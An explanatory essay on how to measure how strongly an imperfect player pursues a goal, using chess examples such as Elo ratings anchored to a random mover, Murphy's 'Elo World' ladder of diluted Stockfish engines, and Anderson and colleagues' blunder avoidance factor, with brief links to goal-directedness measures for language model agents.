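# Measuring how strongly an imperfect player pursues its goal

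## Pursuing a goal and being good at it

Goal-directedness is the degree to which pursuing an objective explains what a player does. The player may be a person, an animal or a computer program, and the objective may be winning a game, finding food or crossing a maze. Philosophers, psychologists and economists have long studied how an observer should attribute goals to others. The question has become more important now that companies use large language models to build agents, which are programs that act over many steps towards a task. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is still no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems. They add that measurement is hard because an agent that fails repeatedly may lack the ability rather than the goal.

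Chess is convenient for studying this difficulty because an observer can list every legal move, the rules define success, and computers have worked out exactly which moves are mistakes in positions with few pieces.

### A position with four legal moves

In one chess position, White has a king on e6 and a pawn on e5, Black has a king on e8, and it is White's turn to move. (Letters name the columns, and numbers name the rows, counted from White's side.) The pawn cannot advance because its own king is directly in front of it. White's king cannot move to d7, e7 or f7 because a king may not step next to the enemy king. White therefore has four legal moves, which take the king sideways to d6 or f6, or diagonally back to d5 or f5.

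An objective (also called a goal or utility function) is the outcome measure that an observer supposes a player is pursuing. It is a hypothesis about the player, and nothing on the board can prove or disprove it. Suppose White's objective is to win, which here means getting the pawn to the eighth row, where it becomes a queen. If White's king moves to d6 or f6, White can force a win. If it steps back to d5 or f5, Black can hold a draw by bringing its own king forward to face it.

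The *minimax value* of a position is the result (win, draw or loss) when both sides play perfectly. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, define a *blunder* as a move that worsens the minimax value for the player who makes it. This position is a win for White, who has four legal moves. Two of them, the moves to d5 and f5, are blunders because they turn the win into a draw. Nobody can compute the minimax value of most chess positions, but for positions with at most six pieces, Anderson et al. looked it up in a *tablebase*, a table that a computer fills in by starting from finished games and working backwards.

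A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, that a player uses to pick an action in each situation. An optimal player never blunders, so it moves to d6 or f6. A *random mover* picks uniformly among the legal moves and throws this win away half the time. An anti-optimal player always picks the worst moves for the stated objective, so it moves to d5 or f5.

A blunder does not always change the result of a game. After White blunders by moving the king back to d5, Black has five legal replies, and three of them (to d8, f7 and f8) make the position winning for White again. White can therefore blunder against a weak opponent and still win, or play a drawn position perfectly against a strong one and only draw. Results depend on the opponent's moves as well as the player's, which is the first reason to be careful with them.

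### What a losing record is evidence for

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of when an observer may ascribe a goal. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) describes someone playing against a chess computer and trying to predict its next move. The player could trace the machine's physical state or follow its program step by step, but both are hopeless in practice with a good chess computer. The player can instead assume that the machine has the goal of checkmate and certain information about the board, then work out the most rational move, and this does work. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. Adopting it is a pragmatic choice, justified when ascribing goals helps to predict behaviour. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) went further, arguing that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense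 of the word.

Both essays make some allowance for imperfect players. The observer starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers that estimate when the play reveals flaws. This leaves open how far to lower it and by what rule. The 1981 essay sets aside limited powers of inference as a difficult problem, but anyone measuring a weak player faces it immediately.

Some people who accept Dennett's view take the prediction to be that the system will *achieve* its goal. Shimi (2020), in *Focus*, objects with the example of two programs that DeepMind built to play the board game Go. It makes sense to model AlphaGo as aiming to win, and it will beat most opponents. But it will consistently lose to AlphaZero, which is strictly better at Go. Nothing inside AlphaGo changes when it faces AlphaZero, so it would be odd to conclude that it has stopped aiming to win.

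Rogers's *Goal-directedness* presents this observation as a puzzle. It aims to treat goals as explanations and rank them by accuracy, explanatory power and simplicity. A chess player might win 10 games out of 100 against much stronger opponents. If "it is trying to win" is read as a forecast that the player will win, it is right 10 times. "It is trying to lose", read the same way, is right 90 times and is no more complicated, so this perverse explanation ranks higher if we judge by results alone.

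The puzzle leaves out how often a player with no goal would have won. If a player wins 10 of 100 games and a random mover would win none against the same opponents, nearly all the evidence about the player's goal comes from its ten wins. A weak player would lose the other ninety games whether it was trying to win, trying to lose or moving at random. Even if the random mover had a true winning rate of one in a thousand, and the games were independent, its chance of winning exactly ten of 100 would be roughly 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷. A player with a true winning rate of 10% would produce that record about 13% of the time. A player trying to lose should win even less often than the random mover, so it would be even less likely to produce the record. The record is therefore overwhelming evidence that the player is trying to win, rather than trying to lose or moving at random.

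The argument assumes that a player does no worse at its own goal than chance would. Rogers discusses a case from Stuart Armstrong that violates this assumption, a "perfect contrarian" that always selects the worst action for its goal. A perfect contrarian whose goal is to lose plays exactly like a champion who wants to win, so no collection of games can distinguish them. Preferring the simpler description does not help much either, because the two descriptions differ in length by only a few operations. The assumption seems mild for chess players, but the data do not establish it.

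The baseline is also uninformative when the opponent is too strong. In Shimi's example, AlphaGo loses every game to AlphaZero, but a random mover would too, so the match is no evidence either way. This makes Shimi's case harder than the losing chess player's if one looks only at results. One could find weaker opponents or examine the moves themselves, which can be informative even in a lost match. In the position above, a single step to d6 or f6 means little, because half of the legal moves are good. Ten correct choices in ten such positions would be much stronger evidence, since a random mover would manage that only once in 1,024 attempts on average.

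Comparison with a random baseline cannot distinguish some pairs of goals. Rogers also describes a wasp that flies into a sugar-water trap. "It wants to be in the trap" predicts where the wasp ends up better than "it wants sugar" does. An insect flying about aimlessly would presumably enter the trap less often, but that difference supports both explanations equally. The baseline can separate trying to win from trying to lose because one gives better results than random play and the other gives worse, whereas wanting sugar and wanting the trap would both lead the wasp into the trap more often than aimless flight. One would have to offer the sugar without the trap to tell these two goals apart.

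Rogers's remedy is to add constraints to the goal: limits on what the player knows and how far it can reason, and any false beliefs it holds. On this account, the wasp wants food for the nest but overestimates its chances of getting out again, which is surely closer to the truth. But Rogers conjectures that with enough freedom in any one of these constraints, an observer can make a simple goal fit any behaviour. A claim that the player was "trying, but limited" is therefore worth little until somebody has measured the limits separately.

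### Three quantities that share a name

Shimi's remedy was a new quantity, *focus*, meant to capture how much a system is trying. It is defined using a reward of 1 for states in which the goal holds and 0 for all others. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, would produce a set of policies with that reward, including half-trained ones. Focus is high when the player's policy is close to one of these policies. A poor Go player can therefore have high focus, because it may resemble a program whose training stopped early.

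The proposal had several problems. If "half-trained" includes no training at all, every policy belongs to the collection and every player has maximal focus. A wider goal always scores at least as well as a narrower one inside it, and the goal "any state at all" scores perfectly, so Shimi suggested discounting goals according to how trivial they are. If the training must visit every state, someone who wants sweet things would score lower for trying an unfamiliar fruit without knowing it was bitter. In the discussion under the post, Shimi conceded that reinforcement learning might be the wrong tool but had no replacement. One commenter distinguished how well a player searches for moves from how long it searches, and this distinction has held up better than the proposal.

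People have measured three different things under the name of goal-directedness. The first is *competence*, which is how well the player does on the objective, whatever the reason. The readers of Dennett whom Shimi criticises in effect used this measure, since they expected a goal-directed system to succeed.

A different measure is how well a goal predicts the player's behaviour, which comes closest to Dennett's own idea. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies this as maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG is how much better a model that assumes the player pursues the goal, with more or less skill, predicts the player's choices than uniform chance does, so a player who loses can still have a positive score.

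In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) use "goal-directedness" only for how fully a player uses the abilities it has. Their measure, GD, is the player's performance above random as a fraction of what its abilities would allow, so a weak player that uses its abilities fully can get the top score. They found that most language models estimated the height of a toy block reasonably well when that was the whole task, but much worse when it was one step in building a tower.

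Everitt and colleagues seem only half right to include MEG in their criticism that earlier AI work often equates goal-directedness with task performance. MEG does not measure success, since a player that reliably picks the worst moves scores as high as one that reliably picks the best. But a player's MEG falls as its moves drift from good towards random, even if the drift comes entirely from lack of skill. MEG therefore does not isolate effort, and MacDermott and colleagues did not intend it to.

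In chess, a player's competence, how well the goal of winning predicts their moves, and the fraction of their ability they use can easily differ. A bored grandmaster playing a simultaneous exhibition against beginners is highly competent, and the goal of winning predicts the moves well, but the grandmaster is using only a fraction of the available skill. A beginner concentrating hard at one of the boards has little skill but may be using all of it. If somebody bribes the grandmaster to lose, competence at winning drops below that of a player who moves at random, but the moves remain highly predictable to anyone who has guessed the real objective. For a player whose best effort is no better than random, the fraction of ability used is undefined because calculating it means dividing zero by zero.

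### The order of work

An observer should define a player's objective narrowly before measuring how strongly the player pursues it. Chess scoring counts a draw as half a win, so a score of 10% over a hundred games may come from ten wins and ninety losses or from twenty draws and eighty losses. The second record would suit a player that only wanted to avoid losing. An observer who hasn't specified the objective can interpret the same score as evidence that the player was trying to win or that it was only trying not to lose.

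The baseline has to face the same opponents or positions as the player. The sources agree on this more than on anything else. Anderson and colleagues compare human blunder rates with those of a player choosing uniformly at random, and a uniformly random policy scores zero on both MEG and GD.

Measurement should come only after that. A high score usually needs little further explanation, but a low one can result from weak ability, weak effort, noise or a different goal. Further tests can distinguish these causes, but the score alone cannot. A player that lacks ability should do better in easier positions, and one that lacks effort may do better when the stakes are higher. When a position is repeated, a noisy player will often choose differently, while a player with another goal will tend to make the same "mistake" again.

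## Rating a player against opponents, with a random mover at the bottom

The usual measure of competence in chess is the Elo rating. Arpad Elo devised it so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and a player's expected score is the average over many games. Against an opponent whose rating is higher by some gap,

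expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400)).

A player can therefore expect to score 0.5 against an equal, about 0.24 against someone 200 points stronger and about 0.09 against someone 400 points stronger. The gap is negative if the opponent is weaker.

The Elo formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating would change no prediction, as Wise (2021) notes in *Elo Ratings for Large Tournaments of Software Agents in Asymmetric Games*. Because the scale has no natural zero, chess organisations anchor it by convention, for example by starting human beginners at 1000. A rating of 1200 therefore doesn't show how far a player is above one that isn't pursuing a win at all. Rating a random mover on the same scale lets us measure that difference.

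### Odds along a chain of opponents

The formula is easier to understand as odds. An expected score of 0.75 is odds of 3 to 1, and a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Adding gaps multiplies odds, so if Ann has odds of 3 to 1 against Bob, and Bob has the same odds against Carla, Ann should have odds of 9 to 1 against Carla even if they have never met. Wise derives this from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a positive number for strength and sets A's chance of beating B at A's strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. The Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of that strength.

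A single number cannot describe every player. A commenter under the forum question *chess elo of random play* imagines an engine that flips a coin before each game. On heads it plays like Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, and on tails it plays like "Worstfish", which looks for the worst moves. It would score about 50% against almost anybody, so it would earn a rating of 1000 against a group of players rated 1000, and 2000 against a group rated 2000. If odds multiplied, the engine's even odds against both groups would mean that the groups were equally strong, but their ratings give the stronger group odds of 316 to 1 against the weaker one.

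### Why the random mover needs a ladder

Random play is bad enough to waste almost any advantage. Another commenter in the same thread considers a random mover with two rooks against a lone king. Ignoring king moves, the random mover has 28 possible moves. One makes progress towards checkmate, one undoes progress and three give away a rook. The commenter calculates that the random mover is about 435 times more likely to lose a rook than to give checkmate.

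In *testing the random mover against small depths*, Blass played a random mover against engines limited to searching one, two or three half-moves ahead. In matches of 500 games, the random mover never won. It drew 75 games against Caissa at depth 1, mostly because Caissa allowed positions to repeat or stalemated the random mover. Two other engines, Berserk and Igel, each won all 500 games at the same depth.

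Five hundred straight losses give only a lower limit for the rating gap. A player who never draws and has a true expected score of 0.006 would lose all 500 games about 5% of the time, so the result is good evidence that the gap exceeds roughly 890 points, but it cannot distinguish a gap of 1,000 from one of 5,000. No finite rating is the best fit for a player who never scores, because a lower one always fits slightly better.

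The solution is a ladder of intermediate players, each of whom scores some points against the next one up. A simple way to build it is to dilute a strong engine by replacing its choice, with some fixed probability on each move, with a random legal move. Varying that probability from 0 to 1 produces players ranging from the undiluted engine to the random mover.

### Murphy's tournament

Tom Murphy VII built such a ladder for "Elo World", a paper in *A Record of the Proceedings of SIGBOVIK 2019* (Association for Computational Heresy, 2019). He ran the games, which took tens of thousands of hours of processor time, and published the code, although SIGBOVIK is a joke conference. Some readers in Coulom's (2019) forum thread, *Elo World, a framework for benchmarking weak chess engines*, could not decide whether the paper was serious.

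The tournament had 53 computer players, including a random mover, several conventional engines, a Nintendo chess program from 1989 and many players that followed one simple rule, some with odd aims such as avoiding checkmate. Fifteen more were versions of Stockfish that made some moves at random and could examine a million positions for each of the others. Every pair played more than 400 games. Murphy gave each player an initial rating of 1000, put the games in random order and corrected the ratings after each one. He went through the games 20 times with smaller and smaller corrections, repeated the whole calculation 19 times and took the median.

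| Share of random moves | Rating |
|---|---|
| All (the random mover) | 439 |
| 15/16 | 521 |
| 3/4 | 752 |
| 1/2 | 976 |
| 1/4 | 1278 |
| 1/8 | 1690 |
| 1/16 | 2020 |
| 1/64 | 2426 |
| 1/1024 | 2638 |
| None (Stockfish) | 2644 |

A few random moves lower a strong player's rating much more than a few strong moves raise a random mover's. Replacing one random move in 64 with a Stockfish move raises the random mover's rating by 24 Elo points, but replacing one Stockfish move in 64 with a random move lowers Stockfish's by 218. The largest step on the ladder is the 412 Elo points between the player that makes one random move in four and the player that makes one in eight. Even across that gap, the weaker player should score about 34 game points in 400 games, so every step is measurable. The whole ladder spans 2,205 Elo points, which implies that the random mover would score about 3 game points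 per million games against Murphy's Stockfish.

People usually quote a rating of 477 for the random mover, as an answer to *chess elo of random play* does. That figure comes from Murphy's later video about the tournament. The video also gives Stockfish a higher rating, 2708, so the gap between the two players hardly changes.

### How far to trust 477

One objection is that about a third of the players in the pool were worse than random (16 of 53 in the printed table). This affects the number 477 but not necessarily the gap. Under Murphy's method, one player gains the points its opponent loses, so the average rating stays at the initial 1000, as the printed ratings confirm. The random mover's 439 therefore puts it 561 points below the average of this pool. Deleting the 16 players below it, keeping every remaining gap and resetting the average to 1000 would lower its rating to 165 without changing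 how anyone plays.

Another objection is that some of the players were deterministic. Two deterministic players repeat the same game whenever they meet with the same colours, so 400 games between them provide no more evidence than two. For example, one of Murphy's players always looked for checkmates, checks, captures and advances, in that order, and when it played itself, Black won every game. The random mover's games vary, so this repetition affects its rating only through its opponents' ratings.

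Human ratings are harder to reconcile with Murphy's rating of 477 for the random mover. People rated 400 to 500 on chess servers know how the pieces move and capture material far more often than chance would. A commenter in *chess elo of random play* expects such a player to beat a random mover consistently, which seems right. But if Murphy's scale matched the servers', the two would be about even. The conflict gets worse if Murphy's scale is instead anchored to Stockfish. If his Stockfish deserves a rating of 3000 on the human scale, the random mover, 2,205 points below it, would be rated near 800.

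Other estimates are mostly lower. The person who asked the forum question guessed 150–300 from the start of a training curve for Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learns by playing itself. One forum commenter who had watched players at the 100-point floor of a rating system guessed about −300. In the Lichess thread *What would be the rating of a random move generator?*, somebody reached −600 by assuming that a player rated 1000 would win more than 99.99% of games against a random mover. The result changes greatly with the assumed percentage, since 99.9% would give about −200 and 99.999% would give −1000.

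These differences greatly change the predicted score against a strong engine. Against an engine rated 3600, a random mover rated 477 should score about 1.6 points per 100 million games. One rated −300 should score about 1.8 points per 10 billion, nearly 90 times less. Even at one game per second, it would take about two years to expect a single point at the higher rating and almost 180 years at the lower one, so direct play is not a practical way to settle which rating is right.

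Blass's results can be used to test the chain lower down, where games take little computing time. Blass also published a rating list of 100 weakened engines, in which Caissa at depth 1 is last with 0 and Berserk at depth 1 has 266. The random mover drew 75 of 500 games against Caissa, which corresponds to a gap of 436 rating points and puts it at −436 on this list. That is 702 rating points below Berserk, so it should score 8 or 9 points in 500 games against Berserk, or about 17 draws if it never wins, but it scored nothing. The errors in the ratings are far too small to explain this. Caissa's programmer replied in the thread that the engine discards some moves too early at depth 1, and that fixing this would be worth about 200 rating points under those conditions. The random mover had benefited from a fault in Caissa that the other engines did not share.

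Muller argues in the thread *Near-random movers* (2019) that this is typical of weak engines. Many are weak because they have bugs, and they lose points to any opponent when a bug appears. Muller guesses that the real gap between engines that search ahead and engines that don't could be as much as 5,000 rating points, with no players in between to measure it.

Diluted engines fill that space, but they have a milder version of the coin-flip problem. An engine that plays one random move in 64 will make no random moves in 53% of 40-move games, and in those games it is just Stockfish. Its rating partly reflects how often that happens. Heavier dilution spreads the randomness more evenly across games, so the problem should affect the middle of Murphy's ladder less than the top.

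Some critics suspect instead that Murphy stopped the calculation before the ratings had moved far enough from 1000. His 20 passes corrected each player's rating more than 400,000 times, so this seems less likely than a poor fit between the model and the players. The close agreement between the 19 runs does not rule this out, since they all began at 1000 and had the same number of passes.

The 477 figure is therefore usable inside Murphy's pool, where it describes the random mover's results against known opponents. Subtracting it from a human rating or a rating on another engine list is a mistake.

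### How high could perfect play be?

A strong player's gap above the random mover would mean more if one also knew how far perfect play lies above it. There is a simple way to put an upper limit on that distance. Suppose that chess is a draw with perfect play. Every drawn position then has at least one move that keeps the draw. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so a random mover finds a drawing move with a probability of at least 1/35. Over a game of 40 moves, it avoids losing with a probability of at least

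(1/35)^40 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁶².

A draw is worth half a point, so the random mover's expected score against a perfect player is at least 8.6 × 10⁻⁶³. The Elo formula converts this to a gap of at most about 24,830 points. If chess is a forced win for one colour, the random mover has the same chance of keeping the win when it plays that colour and no chance of scoring when it plays the other, so the limit is the same.

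One can get a lower figure by replacing the random mover with somebody who avoids ridiculous moves and picks at random among three sensible ones. The gap to perfect play is then at most about 7,750 points. The former world champion Magnus Carlsen, whose rating peaked at 2882, is surely stronger than such a player, so perfect play should be below about 10,640 on the human scale. (The versions of these calculations that circulate on forums give gaps of 24,520 and 7,720 because they round the probabilities up.)

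Both figures depend heavily on the length of the game. Each additional move adds 618 points to the random mover's limit and 191 to the sensible player's. Games between humans last about forty moves, but the average was 64 in one collection of about four million games between computers. Using 64 moves raises the gaps to about 39,650 and 12,330 points. A perfect player could also prolong the game to give its opponent more chances to make mistakes. The rules permit games of several thousand moves, and at that length the random mover's limit exceeds a million points.

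The lower figure, 7,750, may also fail as a limit because a perfect player could aim for drawn positions in which the three sensible-looking moves all lose. Some legal move always keeps the draw in a drawn position, but the only one that does might be a queen sacrifice.

The figure for the random mover has the opposite problem, because it assumes only one move in 35 keeps the draw. If ten in 35 did, the gap over 40 moves would be about 8,800 points. These calculations show that the scale has a lot of room at the top, but they are too sensitive to their assumptions to establish where perfect play falls on it. Estimates that extrapolate from how much engines gain by searching deeper have the same weakness. For example, one gives 6,872 for a game of 40 moves and 10,054 for a game of 64.

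### Players who never blunder

Perfect play may not have a single rating, because many different policies never blunder. Suppose the starting position is a draw. One flawless player might choose at random among all the moves that keep the draw. Almost every opening move probably does, including some that a grandmaster would consider pointless. This player would drift into passive positions and defend them perfectly. It would never lose, but it would rarely threaten to beat a strong engine.

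Another flawless player might use Stockfish to choose among the same drawing moves. Its moves would be harder to answer, so imperfect opponents would make losing mistakes more often. Suppose both players face opponents rated 2500. If the player that chooses at random draws every game, its rating will be 2500, even though it never blunders. If the one using Stockfish wins nine games in ten and draws the rest, it scores 0.95 and its rating will be about 3010.

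The player who draws every game has no fixed rating. Against opponents at 3000 it would get 3000, as the coin-flip engine would.

If a player knows that a particular opponent will miss the refutation, a theoretically losing move may offer better winning chances than any sound one. The engine LeelaQueenOdds starts without its queen and still beats most humans, including strong players who could beat Stockfish if it gave them the same advantage. In ordinary games, though, Stockfish reliably beats Leela. Skill at exploiting weaker opponents is evidently different from skill against the best, and a single rating has to combine them.

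At the highest level, results may not separate players. In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and can use engines. A contributor to the Lichess thread *ELO rating* reports that the 33rd correspondence world championship, which began in 2022, had produced 126 draws and no decisive games. Elo ratings based only on such draws would be equal, although the players' results might differ greatly against weaker opponents.

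### Choosing the player at the bottom

The random mover is the obvious baseline. *Proper Engine Testing*, a guide for chess programmers, recommends it because it is trivial to implement once a program can generate legal moves. A better reason, from Murphy, is that anyone doing a similar project would come up with the same player. The random mover can also play any sequence of legal moves, so no opponent can rely on it to repeat a particular mistake.

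A random mover is not a completely neutral baseline. In chess, a pawn that reaches the last row can become a queen, rook, bishop or knight, and each choice counts as a separate legal move, so a random mover promotes to something other than a queen three times out of four. Anyone using a random baseline should say what counts as one action.

Always playing the first legal move is even simpler, but it makes a poor baseline because the result depends on how the program lists the moves. In Murphy's table, the player that takes the first move by board position is rated 358 and the one that takes the first in alphabetical order is rated 321, both well below the random mover. *Near-random movers* discusses an engine called Iota that also plays the first legal move it finds. When Iota plays itself, it always reaches the same draw by repetition after 14 moves. In a small tournament it scored 8 points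 from 44 games, with 16 draws and no wins, so its score mainly reflects how often its opponents allowed a draw.

A baseline that chooses only among sensible moves already pursues the goal to some degree, because any reasonable way of deciding which moves are sensible uses the objective of winning. A player could therefore score no better than this baseline and still be trying hard to win. The advantage of this baseline is that strong players do not all beat it by margins too large to measure. It is useful for measuring what an expert adds to ordinary caution, but random legal moves are a better comparison for finding out whether a player pursues the goal at all.

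### Running the measurement

If the player is weak, the observer should start with a direct match against the random mover. A hundred games, half with each colour, will give a standard error of at most 0.05 on the average score. A score of 0.65 would be clear evidence that the player does better than chance. The observer needs a ladder of opponents only if the player wins nearly every game.

For stronger players, the observer should choose the pool before seeing any results. Diluted engines are useful opponents because the observer can set their strength as needed, but at least two unrelated engines should be diluted so that a fault like Caissa's does not affect the whole pool. The pool should also include some players that are not dilutions. Deterministic players should be included only if their games start from random opening positions.

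The size of the steps involves a trade-off. Large steps give lopsided results with few informative games, while small steps require more rungs, each of which adds its own error. If the Elo model holds and there are no draws, the standard error of the gap between two neighbours after n games is approximately

174 / √(n × p × (1 − p)),

where p is the weaker player's expected score. For a fixed total number of games, the error over the whole ladder is smallest when the steps are about 417 points, so that the weaker player scores about 8%. With eight steps of 400 points and 400 games for each, the overall gap of 3,200 has a standard error of about 85 points. That is much smaller than the 777 points between the estimates of 477 and −300, so that disagreement does not come from a shortage of games. Fine comparisons between similar players are more expensive. Detecting a gap of 20 points at two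 standard errors takes about 1,200 games without draws, or about 600 if half the games are draws.

Programs do not improve during a tournament unless someone designs them to, so the observer can fit all the ratings at once to the complete table of results. The traditional method, which corrects ratings after each event, can give badly wrong ratings when an event contains many games. Wise gives the example of a player rated 1250 who scores 65% against opponents with the same rating. The correct new rating is close to 1358, but the traditional formula gives 8210 if 400 games are processed as a single event, because it calculates the expected score from the old rating and multiplies the difference between the actual and expected scores by the number of games.

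The main result to report is the player's rating gap above the random mover, with its standard error. Readers also need the list of opponents, the size of each step, the number of games, the share of points that came from draws and the limit on thinking time. The time limit matters because relative strength does not carry over strictly from one limit to another, according to *Playing Strength*, a reference page for chess programmers.

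The observer should then check whether odds really multiply, most easily by matching players two rungs apart. If each player has odds of 10 to 1 against the one below, it should have odds of 100 to 1 against the player two rungs down, who should score about 10 points in 1,000 games. A score of 0 or 40 would be a warning. An engine that performs well for its rating against one opponent and badly against another may just have a peculiar style, but if the predictions miss in the same direction all the way up the ladder, the estimated rating gap between top and bottom is wrong.

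Another useful check is to remove players and recalculate the ratings. The gaps between the remaining players should stay about the same, apart from sampling error. Murphy, who often saw large swings in the ratings when he added players during development, suggested doing this with random subsets of the pool but did not try it. In Blass's two rating lists, the gap between Stockfish with 2,048 positions per move and Stockfish with 1,024 is 326 points on one list and 190 on the other. The difference may partly reflect the different pools, but chance could explain most of it because the lists have only 118 and 198 games per engine.

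Ranking the same results by a different method can also change the order of the players. Murphy imagined a trophy that passes to whoever beats its holder, with a coin flip after a draw, and calculated how often each player would hold it in the long run. A player that tries to put its pieces on squares of its own colour has a slightly lower Elo rating than the random mover, but it would hold the trophy more than five times as often. The order of these two players in the rating table therefore means little, because it depends on the method.

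A single rating fails most clearly when results form a cycle. If A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 70% of the time, the best-fitting ratings are all equal and predict 50% for every match. Playing more games won't fix this. The observer should instead report the player's score against each opponent, including the random mover.

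## Comparing blunders made with blunders available

A player's rating depends on the other players in the pool. Counting blunders avoids this dependence, but a raw count is misleading because some positions allow many more blunders than others. Anderson and colleagues found that players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blunder more often in positions where 90% of the legal moves are blunders than players rated 1200 do in positions where 30% are.

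A fairer test compares the player with a random mover in the same positions. If b of the n legal moves in a position are blunders, its *blunder share* is q = b/n. The random mover is equally likely to pick any legal move, so it blunders with probability q. In the king-and-pawn position described earlier, q is 2/4 = 0.5 for White, and after a step back to d5 it is 3/5 = 0.6 for Black. Anderson and colleagues call this quantity the blunder potential and write it as β.

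In every position, at least one legal move keeps the minimax value, so q is always below 1. It is 0 in a lost position because no move can make the result worse.

### The avoidance factor

Suppose a player picks moves by drawing a ticket from a hat. Each blunder has one ticket and each other legal move has c tickets. There are b tickets for blunders out of b + c(n − b) altogether, so

blunder rate = b / (c(n − b) + b) = q / (c − (c − 1)q).

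The *avoidance factor*, c, is how many times more likely the player is to pick a given non-blunder than a given blunder. When c = 1, the formula gives q, the random mover's blunder rate. A player that never blunders has an infinite c, and an anti-optimal player has c = 0.

The formula is simpler in odds. The random mover's odds of blundering are q to 1 − q, and the player's odds are c times smaller. An observer who knows the player's blunder rate, r, can therefore calculate

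c = ((1 − r)/r) / ((1 − q)/q).

An avoidance factor c of 1/15 indicates a preference for blunders as strong as the preference for other moves when c is 15. The logarithm of c is often more convenient because it gives these two values the same magnitude with opposite signs. It is also closely related to the rationality parameter β, which describes how strongly a modelled player favours better moves.

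### What the 2016 study found

Anderson and colleagues began with about 200 million amateur games from the Free Internet Chess Server and about a million tournament games between the world's strongest players. Of the amateur games, they kept only those in which each player had three minutes for the whole game. From both collections, they took the positions covered by their six-piece tablebase and looked up every legal move. They excluded lost positions. According to the 2017 journal version, they also excluded any other position without a possible blunder and counted a position only once if it recurred within a game. This left 24.6 million amateur decisions and 880,000 elite ones.

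The blunder rate rose smoothly with q in both groups and stayed well below the random mover's rate. The best-fitting avoidance factor was about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the elite players. Those values give the following blunder rates:

| Blunder share q | Random mover (c = 1) | Amateurs (c = 15) | Elite players (c = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
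| 0.9 | 90% | 37.5% | 8.3% |

An elite player facing q = 0.9 should therefore blunder more often than an amateur facing q = 0.5, even though the elite player's avoidance factor is more than six times higher. Some of the difference between 15 and 100 probably comes from time limits, since players in international tournaments usually have much longer than three minutes.

Time pressure affects the blunder rate most when players have almost no time left. With ten seconds left for the rest of the game, the amateurs blundered 5% to 7.5% of the time, depending on their rating. As the remaining time approached zero, every rating group blundered about 11% of the time. An observer comparing two players' avoidance factors should therefore give them the same time limit.

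A rise of 0.2 in q affected the blunder rate more than a difference of 600 rating points. At every value of q, even amateurs rated 1200 blundered less often than those rated 1800 did when q was 0.2 higher. When q rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the random mover's odds of blundering go from 2/3 to 3/2, a factor of 2.25. If the formula holds, the 1800 player's avoidance factor c must therefore be less than about 2.25 times the 1200 player's. Otherwise the 1800 player would blunder no more often at 0.6 than the 1200 player does at 0.4. Yet a difference of 600 rating points implies odds of about 32 to 1 in a game. A modest advantage on each move can add up over dozens of moves, and much of the difference between these players probably shows before only six pieces are left.

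Anderson and colleagues also tried to predict individual blunders. They assembled 600,000 amateur decisions, half of them blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A decision tree, which classifies cases through a series of simple tests, was right 73% of the time when given only q, 55% when given only the two players' ratings, and 53% when given only the time remaining. In a similar task, 720 chess players saw pairs of positions and tried to pick the one where the player had blundered. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the algorithm.

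Skill still matters. The data cover almost the full range of q, so q has a lot of variation to explain. When Anderson and colleagues fixed the exact position, using 25 positions in which players had blundered more than 500 times each, a player's rating alone predicted with 62% accuracy whether they would blunder. An observer who wants to compare players must therefore first control for position.

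### What the blunder share leaves out

The formula treats every position with the same q as equally hard. Some endgame positions appeared thousands of times in the amateur games, so this assumption can be tested on single positions. Anderson and colleagues found several common positions where rating made almost no difference to how often players blundered, and several, which they call skill-anomalous, where stronger players blundered *more*.

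Deliberately sacrificing the result cannot explain the skill-anomalous examples, because the player has a forced win and gains nothing by giving it up. Haste does not seem to explain them either. The pattern remained when Anderson and colleagues kept only decisions in which the player had at least ten seconds left and thought for longer than the median of 0.735 seconds. They suggest a parallel with children who first use "spoke" correctly, then learn the past-tense rule and switch to "speaked". Players may learn a useful rule before they learn its exceptions. A single position is a poor test because a lower c in that position could reflect greater skill.

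The opponent's previous move also seems to affect how often players blunder, although under the rules it has almost no bearing on which moves are good. Anderson and colleagues compared the two most common routes to each frequent position. In more than 10% of cases, the blunder rates differed by at least five percentage points. Some of these differences are probably noise, because each route needed only 50 occurrences to qualify. If both routes had 50 occurrences and a true blunder rate of 5%, a difference that large would appear about a quarter of the time.

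*Complexity and Satisficing* (Salant and Spenkuch, 2024) provides stronger evidence that q is incomplete. It examines about 227 million endgame decisions by roughly 237,000 experienced players on Lichess, a free chess server. All the decisions came from winning positions with at most six pieces in which at least one legal move would have given up the win. The players made such a move about 6% of the time.

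Salant and Spenkuch measured the *depth* of a winning move as the number of moves to checkmate if the winner plays as fast as possible and the loser resists as long as possible. Increasing a winning move's depth by one standard deviation, about 18 moves, lowered the chance that players chose it by 13.9 percentage points, with the number and depth of the other moves held fixed. Some of this drop could reflect a preference for quick wins, but deeper moves are also harder to judge. In an experiment, 3,966 online players judged whether a highlighted move was winning, drawing or losing, and they were less accurate when the move was deeper. Two positions can therefore have the same q even though one has an obvious checkmate and the other a win that takes 40 accurate moves.

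The avoidance factor is thus an average over a particular set of positions, so it allows a fair comparison between players who face the same set, or sets with a similar mix of depths. One player's c from simple endings is not comparable with another's from long, difficult ones, even if q is the same throughout.

### Measuring one player

Suppose an observer gives a player 200 positions with q = 0.4 and the player blunders in 10 of them. The random mover would blunder in about 80. The player's blunder rate is 0.05, so

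c = (0.95/0.05) / (0.6/0.4) ≈ 12.7.

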